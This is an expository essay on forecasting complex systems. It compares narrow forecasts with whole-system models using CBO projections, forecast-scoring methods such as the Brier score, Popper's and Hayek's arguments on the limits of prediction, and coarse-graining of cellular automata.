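# Narrow Forecasts and Whole-System Models of Complex Systems

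## What a forecast covers and how it is tested

Forecasting a complex system means stating in advance how something with many interacting parts, such as an economy, an epidemic, the weather or a field of technology, will develop. Forecasters disagree about how much of the system to cover at once. Some hold that only narrow forecasts, of one or a few measurable variables with a date attached, can be clearly right or wrong. Others build whole-system models, which compute many interacting variables together, because a forecast of unemployment that ignores interest rates can fail because of that omission. The dispute is partly philosophical, since Karl Popper and Friedrich Hayek both argued that there are limits in principle to predicting societies, but it now also has a long empirical record. Much of the vocabulary needed to understand that record comes from meteorology, where people have argued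 about how to grade forecasts for more than a century.

### Complex systems

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a complex system. Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011), in *What is a complex system?*, reviewed the attempts and found no concise definition, let alone one that all disciplines accept. San Miguel, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in Complex Systems Science*, list more than a dozen typical features. The ones that matter most for forecasting are many interacting parts, feedback (an effect that returns to alter its own cause) and sensitivity to small differences in the starting state. They also distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. Unlike the parts of a society, each of a modern airliner's millions of parts has a known role and behaves in a well-understood way.

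Traffic is an everyday example. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues put identical cars on a flat 314-metre ring inside a baseball stadium, with no junctions or narrow stretches, and asked the drivers to aim for 30 km/h (*Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, 2013). Traffic flowed smoothly with 25 cars and jammed with 32 to 34. With 28 to 30, the team saw both smooth and jammed flow at the same density. In one run with 30 cars, a cluster of nearly stopped vehicles travelled backwards around the ring at about 20 km/h.

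When a driver gets slightly too close to the car in front and brakes, the driver behind brakes a little harder. On a crowded ring, the disturbance grows until it comes back round to where it started. Studying the specifications of a single car would not reveal this. At intermediate densities, a small disturbance can determine whether a jam forms.

On the first day of the experiment, the team ran 35 and then 40 cars, well above the jamming density, but the swings in speed did not grow as they did later. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to extremely cautious drivers and left that day, except for the warm-up runs, out of their main analysis. The claim that 28 or more cars can jam therefore holds only if people drive in a certain way, and a forecast based on it should state that condition.

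### The four dimensions of scope

A forecast's scope is what the forecaster commits to. It has four dimensions: the variables covered, the level of detail, the lead time (how far ahead the forecast extends) and the conditions under which the forecast applies. A forecast can be narrow in one dimension and broad in another.

One narrow question about the US economy is whether the unemployment rate for December 2027, as first published, will be below 4.5 percent. A broader forecast is the yearly outlook from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the agency that gives Congress its budget and economic estimates.

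| Dimension | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | The unemployment rate | Growth, jobs, prices, interest rates, federal revenue, spending and debt |
| Detail | One national figure, above or below a threshold | Yearly values, with revenue by source and spending by budget account |
| Lead time | About a year | Ten years |
| Conditions | None: the forecast stands whatever happens | Tax and spending laws stay broadly as they are |

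In its February outlook, CBO (2026) projected that unemployment would reach 4.6 percent in 2026 and fall to 4.2 percent in 2032, that inflation would return to near 2 percent in 2030, and that federal debt would climb from 101 percent of GDP to 120 percent in 2036. The economic projections assumed the trade policy in place on 20 November 2025. The Supreme Court then struck down most of the tariffs, which CBO estimated would add $2 trillion to deficits from 2026 to 2036 (Fortune, 2026). CBO raised its deficit estimate for fiscal 2026 alone from $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion, mainly because of the lost tariff revenue (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026). A condition of the forecast had failed, which is different from a modelling error in the usual sense. Someone who had forecast a $1.9 trillion deficit without conditions would have to count the difference as an error, so in this respect answering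 a short, narrow question carries more risk of being wrong.

The example also shows that "narrow" can describe either what a forecast predicts or the model used to produce it. CBO's 4.6 percent for unemployment is one number from a very broad exercise, and anyone can check it separately. Someone who only cares about unemployment can also run a model of the whole economy to forecast it. An argument for predicting fewer things is therefore not automatically an argument for modelling less of the economy.

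### Forecast, projection, scenario, simulation

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A projection states what would follow if certain conditions held, without claiming that they will. The same numbers can be either, depending on what the author claims. According to *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a projection becomes a forecast once someone labels it "most likely". The panel's later definitions, which California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, reproduces, add a difference in method. A climate prediction starts from a particular state of the climate and estimates how it will evolve, while a climate projection simulates the response to a scenario of future emissions.

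Projections and predictions are hard to separate in practice. An undated edition of CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* states that the agency's baseline projections "are not predictions of budgetary or economic outcomes". Yet CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, calls the economic part a forecast, and publishes comparisons of its projections with what happened, so it is understandable that readers treat the projections as predictions.

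A scenario is a described course of events or set of conditions. It can stand alone as a story or serve as an input to a model. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) uses four economic scenarios as inputs, all worse for the budget than the agency's own forecast, and calculates the deficit in each. Each scenario added between $166 billion and $379 billion to a projected ten-year total of $24.4 trillion. Each figure is a projection, conditional on its scenario.

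Simulation is a method of running a model forward, usually step by step on a computer, to see how its variables develop. The output can serve as a forecast or as a projection. CBO uses everything from spreadsheet calculations to large-scale simulation models, according to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026). *Experiments, Prediction And Simulation*, a University of Leeds teaching page, argues that the word "prediction" very rarely fits the output of a simulation, because models leave variables out and small disturbances can change the result. Its example is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s study of the world economy whose critics attacked illustrative scenarios as if they were failed predictions. The warning is fair for models of society but too strong as a general rule, because weather forecasts are also the output of simulations, and people rightly hold forecasters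 to them.

### How to test a forecast

A test starts with a resolution rule, which fixes in advance what data will settle the question and when. The US unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of households, which a government shutdown stopped in October 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* explains that the data were not collected afterwards, so no rate exists for that month. A forecast for October 2025 therefore can't be scored unless its author specified a fallback, such as the next month's figure. The rule also has to name which version of the data counts, because estimates can be revised; the Bureau scheduled a revision of its January 2026 estimates for March. Because the survey covers only a sample of households, small changes in the rate may be noise. In September 2025 a change had to reach 0.21 percentage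 points to be statistically significant at the 90 percent level, so the result of a question that depends on a tenth of a point partly reflects sampling error.

The forecasts are then scored. Probabilities of yes-or-no events are usually scored with the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. If *f* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the score is (*f* − *o*)², averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The original version, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), added the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores are double the modern ones.

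Brier's aim was a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. Squared error manages this. If the true chance is *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which rearranges to

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot control the first term, and the second is smallest when *f* equals *p*. If the true chance is 80 percent, forecasting 80 percent gives an average score of 0.16. Raising the forecast to 100 percent or lowering it to 60 percent gives an average score of 0.20.

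A score of 0.16 means little alone, because some events are easier than others. If something happens on one day in a hundred, a person who says "1 percent" every morning will score about 0.01 while knowing nothing about any particular day. So testers compare the method with a baseline, a simple rival such as "no change from the last observation" or "the long-run average". Skill measures the improvement:

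skill = 1 − (method's score ÷ baseline's score).

A perfect method has a skill of 1, a method no better than the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. Brier worked through ten real rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a baseline that always forecast a 30 percent chance of rain would have scored 0.42. The skill of the forecasts is therefore 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55.

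The same formula works for quantities such as temperature or GDP, with the size of the error in place of the Brier score. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, under the World Meteorological Organization, gives a sample of ten daily temperature forecasts. From the second day on, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.4°C. Repeating the previous day's temperature would have been off by 4.6°C, so the skill is about 0.46.

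Testing probability forecasts requires many cases. A single forecast is nearly impossible to grade, since an event with a 20 percent chance sometimes happens. The Joint Working Group warns that skill scores are unstable in small samples and that rarer events need more cases. By that standard, Brier's ten forecasts are too few to establish more than very little about the forecasters, though they illustrate the arithmetic.

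A broad forecast supplies many numbers to check, but they count as separate tests only if they are independent. The tariff ruling moved customs revenue, the deficit and the debt together, so treating those as separate failures counts one event several times. Pooling unlike cases can also make a method look more skillful than it is. If a sample combines a desert and a rainforest and the baseline is their joint average, merely telling the two apart will register as skill.

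Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events given an 80 percent chance should happen about 80 percent of the time. To check this, testers group forecasts by stated probability and compare each group's probability with how often the event occurred. Small samples can mislead, because even if a forecaster's 80 percent forecasts are exactly right, six or fewer events out of ten will occur about one time in eight. A forecast can also be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, forecasting a 30 percent chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster must also distinguish wet days from dry ones, and the Brier score rewards both abilities.

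The last requirement is an out-of-sample test, which compares a model's output with data that played no part in building or fitting the model. Fitting means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches known data. With enough parameters, modellers can match almost any history, including accidents that will not recur, which is called overfitting. San Miguel and colleagues point out that models of complex systems need as much data as possible and yet are prone to overfitting. Forecasts of the real future are out-of-sample automatically. To test a model on past data, modellers have to hold some of the data back, and this is hard to do strictly when they already know about the events, such as a recession, that the model is supposed to predict.

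Baselines also need care. The 30 percent baseline relied on hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand that it would rain on exactly three of Brier's ten occasions. With a baseline of 20 percent, which Brier supposed might come from climate records, the baseline score is 0.44 and the skill rises slightly, to 0.57. Conditional projections need additional methods, because they can't be scored directly when their conditions aren't met.

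### Testable, accurate, useful

The question of whether forecasts of complex systems should be narrow combines three questions: whether narrowing makes them more testable, more accurate, and more useful. The answers may differ, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In *What is a good forecast?*, Allan Murphy (1993) made a similar distinction for weather forecasts between consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster thinks), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it helps someone make a better decision). Quality and value correspond roughly to accuracy and usefulness. Testability is not on his list, perhaps because a daily weather forecast can be checked so soon. It is an immediate concern for a forecast about a society in 2050, which can't be checked until then.

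Whether a forecast can be tested depends mostly on its wording, so a reader can often judge this before the outcome is known. Judging its accuracy requires a track record and a comparison with other forecasts of the same variable, at the same lead time and under the same conditions. If one person forecasts next month's unemployment well and another forecasts the shape of the economy in 2036 badly, the difference mainly shows that the first question was easier.

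A forecast's usefulness depends on who is using it and what they are deciding. The Joint Working Group cites a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of high quality and little value. Its opposite example is a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts every one in the wrong place. The model would do poorly on standard scores, but it might be very useful to a forecaster writing a public warning. The European weather centre ECMWF assesses value by weighing the cost of a precaution against the loss it avoids, as when a regional governor has to decide whether to evacuate. If evacuating costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the governor should act on any probability above 10 percent, so a better forecast that raises the probability from 30 percent to 80 percent would not change the decision.

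## The philosophical case against predicting whole societies

The philosopher of science Karl Popper and his friend, the economist Friedrich Hayek, both argued that some forecasts of societies are impossible, no matter how skilled the forecaster. Popper criticized what he called historicism, the view that social science exists mainly to predict the course of history and can do so by finding the laws or trends behind it. His chief example was Marxism. Hayek argued against economists who believed they could steer an economy by its measurable totals. Both men wanted more modest predictions, but they recommended giving up different things.

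### Prediction and prophecy

In his essay "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", Popper began by observing that scientific predictions are usually conditional. For example, water will boil if someone heats it enough, and a black market will develop if goods are short, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes illegal trading. He called an unconditional prediction a prophecy.

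Science can sometimes produce unconditional predictions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, in Popper's account, a conditional prediction combined with a statement that its conditions hold gives an unconditional one. For example, a doctor who knows that scarlet fever causes a rash, and who has diagnosed a patient with scarlet fever, can predict unconditionally that the patient will get a rash.

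The difficulty comes with long lead times. The doctor's conditions only have to hold for a few days, but a forecast of a society in fifty years needs its conditions to hold, or to change in known ways, for all fifty. Popper thought this possible only in systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because empty space protects the solar system from outside interference and the planets keep repeating the same motions. Society has no such protection, and its most striking changes have no precedent, so the successful prediction of eclipses is no reason to expect that revolutions can be predicted too.

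Popper's conditional predictions resemble CBO's projections. Turning CBO's deficit figures into an unconditional forecast would have required predicting the Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs. Popper, however, wanted conditional predictions to rest on a tested theory, whereas a projection can come from any model.

This is a strong argument against prophecies that span generations, but a weaker one against prediction in general. The atmosphere never repeats itself exactly either, yet tomorrow's weather forecast is still useful. A forecast's usefulness depends on how quickly disturbances build up compared with its lead time. Even Popper thought the rise of new religions and tyrannies was repetitive enough for a student of history to foresee it to a limited degree.

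### Trends and wholes

Many forecasts of society extend a trend. Popper objected that trends are not laws. A law holds whenever certain conditions are met, while a trend is a fact about one place and period, and it can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He accepted that trends exist and are useful to know about. But forecasters need to explain a trend before they can rely on it, because otherwise they don't know what keeps it going.

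The encyclopedia entry's conclusion that no prediction can rest on a trend is too strong as a claim about accuracy. In *Predictions*, a post on the blog Understanding Society from around the start of 2009, the philosopher Daniel Little cites demographers' projection that non-Hispanic whites would be a minority of the US population by 2042. Many of the people in that projection were already alive, and populations change slowly. Demographers also know much about what sustains the trend, which is what Popper asked for.

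Historicists also misjudge causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Historians explain the French Revolution by choosing a few earlier conditions from an indefinitely large number, and they already know the outcome. A forecaster has to choose without knowing it, and will probably choose wrongly. I think this objection applies just as much to narrow forecasting, because someone who predicts unemployment from three variables assumes that the rest won't matter.

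Popper's objection to holism, the study of societies as wholes, depends on a distinction between two meanings of "whole", which Herbert Marcuse quotes in his review *Historical Laws* (1959). The word can mean the features that make something an organised structure instead of a heap, and Popper did not object to studying those. It can also mean all of a thing's properties and all the relations between its parts. Popper argued that nobody can study a whole in this second sense, because every description is selective. He also argued that nobody can control one, because each new control creates new social relations that would also need controlling.

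Marcuse doubted that the holists Popper had in mind existed, and modern modellers are certainly not holists of that kind. A model with a thousand economic variables still leaves out nearly everything about the people in the economy. Whole-system models therefore describe wholes in Popper's first, acceptable sense. His argument does not rule them out, but it does imply that every such model omits something and that its builders should be able to say what it is.

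Popper's programme for social science creates some need for whole-system models. He wanted social scientists to trace the unintended effects of intentional actions. For example, someone who wants to buy a house does not want local prices to rise, but entering the market as a buyer tends to raise them. To follow these effects further, to other buyers, builders and lenders, social scientists would have to model several variables that affect one another.

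### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

Popper came to think that these arguments showed historicism to be a poor method without refuting it. He offered a refutation in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which *Can we predict the future course of history?*, on the blog naimisha_forest, quotes. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
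2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for historical prediction.
5. Therefore historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Popper defended it informally by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had worked out exactly what the internet would be and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. In *The Open Universe* (1982), Popper also claimed to prove formally that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A teacher can often predict what a pupil will know next year because the teacher already knows it, but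 nobody already knows what a whole society has yet to discover.

The first premise supports a conclusion about the future only if knowledge continues to shape history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this assumption by pointing to evidence that knowledge always has. This inference from a trend is very reasonable, but a strict follower of Popper should be uneasy about it.

The conclusion in step 3 is also broader than the premises allow, and Popper said so in the same preface. The argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge might affect them. He thought economic theories could still be tested by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. The blog's author adds that the argument need not rule out cliodynamics, the mathematical study of historical change associated with Peter Turchin, who tests models against historical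 data and says he is not making prophecies.

The argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not predicting rates or totals. Suppose a thousand laboratories each have a one-in-ten chance of making a publishable discovery next year, independently of one another. The expected total is 100, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. The total will very probably fall between 80 and 120, and a forecaster can work this out without knowing what any of the discoveries will be.

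Now suppose that one laboratory might invent an instrument early in the year that doubles everyone else's chances of making a discovery. The total will be near 100 without the instrument and near 200 with it, so the forecaster needs to know whether it will be invented. Popper's argument therefore applies to a rate of discovery that a single discovery can change, but is much weaker when the rate is the sum of many small, separate contributions. Even then, a steady rate of discovery is a trend, so his earlier warning about trends still applies.

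Some forecasts fall in between. A person can name an open problem and estimate when someone will solve it without knowing the solution. Scientists can also use existing theory to predict what they will find. In the nineteenth century, Adams and Leverrier used Newtonian mechanics to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and the astronomer Galle then found Neptune there. Popper could reply that the calculation already contained the important knowledge. That seems right, but then "future knowledge" in his second premise covers only what nobody can yet derive.

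Alexander Rosenberg discussed the connection between innovation and social forecasting in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction* (1993). The works he cites include Popper's books and attempts at practical political forecasting, such as a 1985 book on the future of Hong Kong by Bueno de Mesquita, Newman and Rabushka. Such forecasts are a useful test case for Popper's argument because the outcome of a negotiation between governments may depend far more on what each side wants than on new scientific discoveries. Where it does, the growth of knowledge is no obstacle to forecasting the outcome.

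### Hayek's pattern predictions

Hayek argued that no observer can collect all the knowledge reflected in market prices, even though that knowledge already exists. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he borrowed the mathematician Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganised and organised complexity. Statistics about the parts can replace information about each one when complexity is unorganised, but averages are not enough when it is organised, because the result also depends on how the individual parts connect. Hayek classed markets as organised. Their prices reflect what countless buyers and sellers know about their own circumstances.

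His illustration was a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find out those things. A spectator who knows the rules of various games will still soon recognise which one is being played and know what kinds of action to expect.

Hayek called this a pattern prediction, meaning one that describes the general features of the structure that will form but says nothing specific about its individual elements. It relies on an "explanation of the principle", which describes how a kind of system works without the data needed to derive a particular case. He thought Darwin's theory of natural selection was probably the best example.

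A textbook market shows what such a prediction contains. Let buyers demand *a* − *bp* units at price *p*, and let sellers supply *c* + *dp*, with *b* and *d* positive. The two are equal when

*p* = (*a* − *c*) ÷ (*b* + *d*).

Without numbers for the four letters, nobody can calculate the price. But the equation still implies that if demand rises (a larger *a*) and nothing else changes, the price will rise, so a fall would count against the theory. Hayek made the same point about the much larger systems of equations that economists use for whole economies. He cited Vilfredo Pareto, a founder of this approach, who thought it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could gather all the data.

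Hayek insisted that pattern predictions are falsifiable, but he conceded that they are a "second best" and that complex phenomena make it harder to test explanations and eliminate bad ones. An introduction to a reprint of his 1964 essay *The theory of complex phenomena* describes a "hard choice" between testability and insight, in which Hayek was willing to relax the demand for testability. It also suggests that some testability can be recovered, because a theory that predicts a change from orderly to chaotic behaviour may also predict where the change occurs, which researchers can measure. In the traffic experiment on the circular track, the claim that the ring jams at around 30 cars is easier to prove wrong than the claim that crowded roads jam.

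Hayek applied this idea to extensive unemployment, which he attributed to a mismatch between the distribution of demand and that of labour. He admitted that economists could not test this explanation statistically, because nobody knows what the right prices and wages would be. He nevertheless called it correct and drew strong conclusions about policy from it, saying he preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to false precision. But an imprecise account can also be false, and without the missing data, others could neither confirm nor refute his.

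### Narrow claims and coarse claims

Popper asks forecasters to make limited claims and state their conditions. Hayek allows claims about an entire order, as long as those claims leave out the detail. Both restrict what a forecast can claim, but Popper's standard favors narrow forecasts, which cover few variables, while Hayek's allows coarse ones, which cover many variables vaguely. A forecast that meets one standard may therefore fail the other.

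In *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* (2015), Scott Scheall separates two reasons why a prediction may lack detail. With a data problem, the theory includes every relevant variable, but nobody knows their values. With a theory problem, the theory is missing some of the variables or connections, so even perfect data would not produce a precise prediction. In his Nobel lecture, Hayek attributed the difficulty to the data problem. Scheall finds the theory problem implied elsewhere in Hayek's work, especially in a 1956 essay arguing that hardly any social event falls within a single discipline.

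Better surveys help with missing data, but not with a theory that lacks the right variables. A model without courts in it could not have derived the tariff ruling, however many economic statistics it had.

Scheall then ranks predictions by how many possible events they rule out, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all but one). He compares a theory that has all its variables but no data, and so predicts a complete pattern without any detail, with one that has only the minimum number of variables but full data for them, and so predicts part of the pattern in complete detail. Scheall concludes that philosophy alone cannot settle which rules out more events, because that depends on the particular theories and data. It also depends on which variables are missing, since a few important ones may contribute more than many minor ones.

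Hayek had a reason to distrust narrow forecasts. In a passage Scheall quotes, he argued that a relationship between two variables holds only for one set of values of all the others. If *y* = *xz* and *z* stays at 2, raising *x* by 1 raises *y* by 2. If *z* changes to −1, raising *x* by 1 lowers *y* by 1. A forecaster who studied only *x* and *y* while *z* was 2 would find a reliable rule, but it would reverse when *z* became negative. This is a reason to include *z* in the model, but the forecaster can still publish a prediction of *y* alone.

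Popper's account of testability gives only limited support to narrow forecasts. He held that the more a statement asserts, the less probable it is and the more severely scientists can test it. If forecasts of unemployment, inflation and debt each have an 80 percent chance of being right, and are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. The combined forecast is more likely to be wrong than a forecast of any one variable, so by Popper's standard it is more testable. Vagueness makes a forecast hard to refute, and a forecast of a single variable can be vague too.

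### How much of a society can a forecaster cover?

In *Predictions*, Little defends forecasts of limited outcomes that give a range of possibilities with probabilities and are based on known causes and the strategies of powerful actors. He also accepts extending stable trends into the near future. But he argues that forecasting the total state of a society from its present state and a set of laws is "entirely indefensible", because societies are not systems of variables linked by precise laws.

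His own examples complicate the distinction. He thinks social scientists struggle to answer whether introducing small high schools will improve student performance in Chicago, but can answer, at least with probabilities, whether Michigan's unemployment rate will exceed 10 percent within six months. Both questions are narrow, since each concerns one outcome in one place. The school question is harder because it asks for the effect of an intervention. Nobody knows the size of that effect, and it may interact with other changes, such as rising unemployment, however narrow the question is.

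One reader replied to Little that practical obstacles, however large, do not make a total forecast impossible in principle. This is correct, but it doesn't much help anyone who has to make a forecast with today's data and theories.

A reader gives a better reply in a comment on *Revisiting Popper*, another of Little's posts. Little had used a young planetary system, full of orbiting debris, as an example of something physicists understand but cannot predict, even in broad outline. The reader answered that simulations make reliable predictions about systems of many gravitating bodies without a general formula for their motion, and that climate models work in the same way. The lack of a formula is indeed no barrier, since a computer can calculate the forces, move every body a little and repeat. Small errors in the starting positions may still grow until individual orbits are unpredictable,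 but a simulation can sometimes predict broader features even then.

The reply also shows a gap in Little's argument. The objection to total forecasts does not apply to the wide range of models that predict more than one limited outcome but less than the total state of a society. These models can follow many interacting variables and attach probabilities to the results without precise laws or a complete description. The comparison with planets is still generous to social modellers, who have no law as dependable as gravity for predicting how a government will respond to an uprising, so nobody should trust a simulated society further than its out-of-sample tests support.

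## When fewer variables make a system predictable

Physicists and computer scientists have used simple artificial systems to study when a system's broad features stay predictable even though its details do not. Because they know every rule of these systems, they can test exactly which details a forecaster can ignore and what a forecast loses by leaving them out.

### Computational irreducibility

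An astronomer can find where an idealised planet will be in a thousand years by putting the date into a formula, without tracing the orbits in between. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many other processes have no such shortcut. He calls them computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting what they will do takes almost as many steps of computation as the process itself. He contrasts them with simple programs in which 20 steps are enough to determine the outcome of a million steps.

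This looks like a worse problem for forecasters than Hayek's missing data, because it would remain even if they had all the data. Simulation is still possible, since a computer may get through the steps faster than the real system does. But if the steps include every decision by every member of a society, no computer could get through them fast enough, and a formula with three or four variables would seem hopeless.

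Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every time step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight combinations, so a rule is a list of eight answers, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each rule's number comes from reading its answers as a binary number:

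| Left, centre and right cells now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre cell next, rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre cell next, rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under rule 128, any run of 1s with a 0 at each end shrinks until it disappears. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random.

Irreducibility is easier to suspect than to prove. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for settling whether computing the *n*th value in the centre column of rule 30, starting from a single 1, takes at least *n* steps. The question was still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, a page on the website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler. The best-established case of irreducibility among the 256 rules is rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row.

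### Replacing a detailed system with a simpler one

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld pointed out that the pessimistic argument assumes forecasters need infinite precision, when they usually only want to know about large-scale features. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore looked for ways to replace one automaton with a simpler one that would still get those features right.

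They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and chose a projection *P*, which turns each block into a single coarse cell. Then they looked for a rule *B* that could run on the coarse cells alone. If *A* is the detailed rule and *x* is the starting row, the condition is

*P*(*A*ᴺ(*x*)) = *B*(*P*(*x*)) for every *x*,

where *A*ᴺ means running *A* for *N* steps. In words, running the detailed system and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining the start and then running the simple system. If two starting rows look the same after coarse-graining but lead to different coarse results, no rule *B* can be right about both, and the attempt fails.

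Rule 146 passes this test with blocks of three. Let a coarse cell be 1 if its block is 111, and 0 otherwise. The table shows that only 111, 100 and 001 produce a 1. Suppose three neighbouring cells all become 1. If the first came from 100, the second must have come from 001, and the third would then come from a group beginning with 01, which always produces 0. If the first came from 001, the second would come from a group beginning with 01. All three must therefore have come from 111, so three adjacent 1s can only come from five adjacent 1s.

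By the same reasoning, the five 1s came from seven, and the seven from nine. A block is therefore 111 after three steps only if that block and both its neighbours were 111 at the start. The converse also holds, because nine 1s always shrink to three in three steps. This is rule 128 applied to blocks instead of cells.

Rule 128 can also be predicted without simulating every step. A coarse cell is 1 after *t* coarse steps only if it and the *t* nearest cells on each side all started as 1. To predict a coarse cell 1,000 coarse steps ahead, which is 3,000 steps of rule 146, a forecaster can check 2,001 starting blocks.

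The large simplifications in Israeli and Goldenfeld's work came from ignoring details that matter a great deal to the system but not to the chosen aggregate. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they changed a small segment of a starting row for rule 146 without changing the row's coarse version. The effect spread without limit, but the coarse forecast remained correct. They also tried discarding only details whose effects soon die out. With blocks of six cells, this reduced the number of possible block patterns only from 64 to 62.

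This is good evidence for coarse forecasts, such as Hayek's pattern predictions, but weaker evidence for narrow ones. Rule 128 still describes the whole row, and forecasting a single block requires knowing more of its surroundings as the lead time grows.

### Valid aggregates and useful ones

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants, which swap left with right or 0 with 1. The first three rules look random, but rule 154 produces simple repeating or nested patterns, so how complicated a system looks is not a reliable guide to whether it has a simpler description.

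The failures may only mean that nobody has found the right projection. A block of *N* cells has 2ᴺ patterns, so there are 2^(2ᴺ) − 2 projections that label each pattern 0 or 1 and use both labels. There are 14 for blocks of two cells, 65,534 for blocks of four, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a search that abandons a partial choice as soon as it leads to a contradiction, which made it possible to cover blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. The search found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, but none for the 16 remaining rules.

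Many successful coarse-grainings are not very useful. Of Song and Grochow's 56 new ones, 32 lead to rules 0 and 255, which immediately set every cell to the same value. Israeli and Goldenfeld's reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 is of this kind. Under rule 110, the sequence 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If a block of five cells counts as 1 when it is 01010 and as 0 otherwise, the coarse row is always all 0s after the first coarse step. This forecast is always right, but it predicts only that 01010 will not reappear.

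Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, describe rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" at the right level of description. I think this overstates the result, because rule 110's interesting behaviour is as hard to predict as before. Israeli and Goldenfeld conceded that the example might seem trivial and looked for better ones. Their best was a 14-state automaton by Albert and Culik that can also carry out any computation. It has a four-state coarse version that tracks three kinds of persistent structure. The original design left part of the rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it in so that the cell stays unchanged in those cases, which probably helped.

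Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, measured how informative coarse descriptions are. They used mutual information, which is how much knowing the coarse row reduces uncertainty about the detailed one, and they allowed coarse rules that are sometimes wrong. For rule 162 with blocks of two, they compared an exact coarse version (rule 128) with an approximate one (rule 170):

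| Coarse version of rule 162 | Information after 4 coarse steps | After 10 coarse steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 128, exact | 0.276 bits | 0.093 bits |
| Rule 170, approximate | 1.879 bits | 1.825 bits |

The exact version tracks a feature that soon dies out, after which its forecasts are all 0s, and correct. The approximate version makes mistakes but tracks diagonal stripes that persist. By the tenth step it carries about twenty times as much information as the exact version, and the gap widens with lead time. A forecaster who judged the two only by how often they were right would still choose the exact version.

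Even a natural-looking aggregate can leave out something important. Rule 184 is a crude model of one-lane traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. When cells are grouped into blocks of two, the number of cars in each block is enough to follow the traffic jams exactly. Blocks of four have five possible car counts, but the coarse versions that Israeli and Goldenfeld found need six states, because some blocks with the same number of cars behave differently. Similarly, when real drivers circled the track at intermediate densities, the same number of cars could either flow or jam.

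We also shouldn't expect a success rate of 240 out of 256 elsewhere. With blocks of two, Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules. These blocks have four possible patterns, so each elementary rule also defines a four-state automaton. When they tried four-state automata with random rule tables instead, they could coarse-grain only about one in 16 million. They argue that a rule for large blocks has an enormous table, but one full of regularities, because every entry follows from the elementary rule's eight outputs. People do not all follow one short rule, so this explanation gives no reason to think that most aggregates of a society will be predictable.

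### Pressure and temperature

The standard physical example of successful coarse-graining is the ideal gas law,

*pV* = *nRT*,

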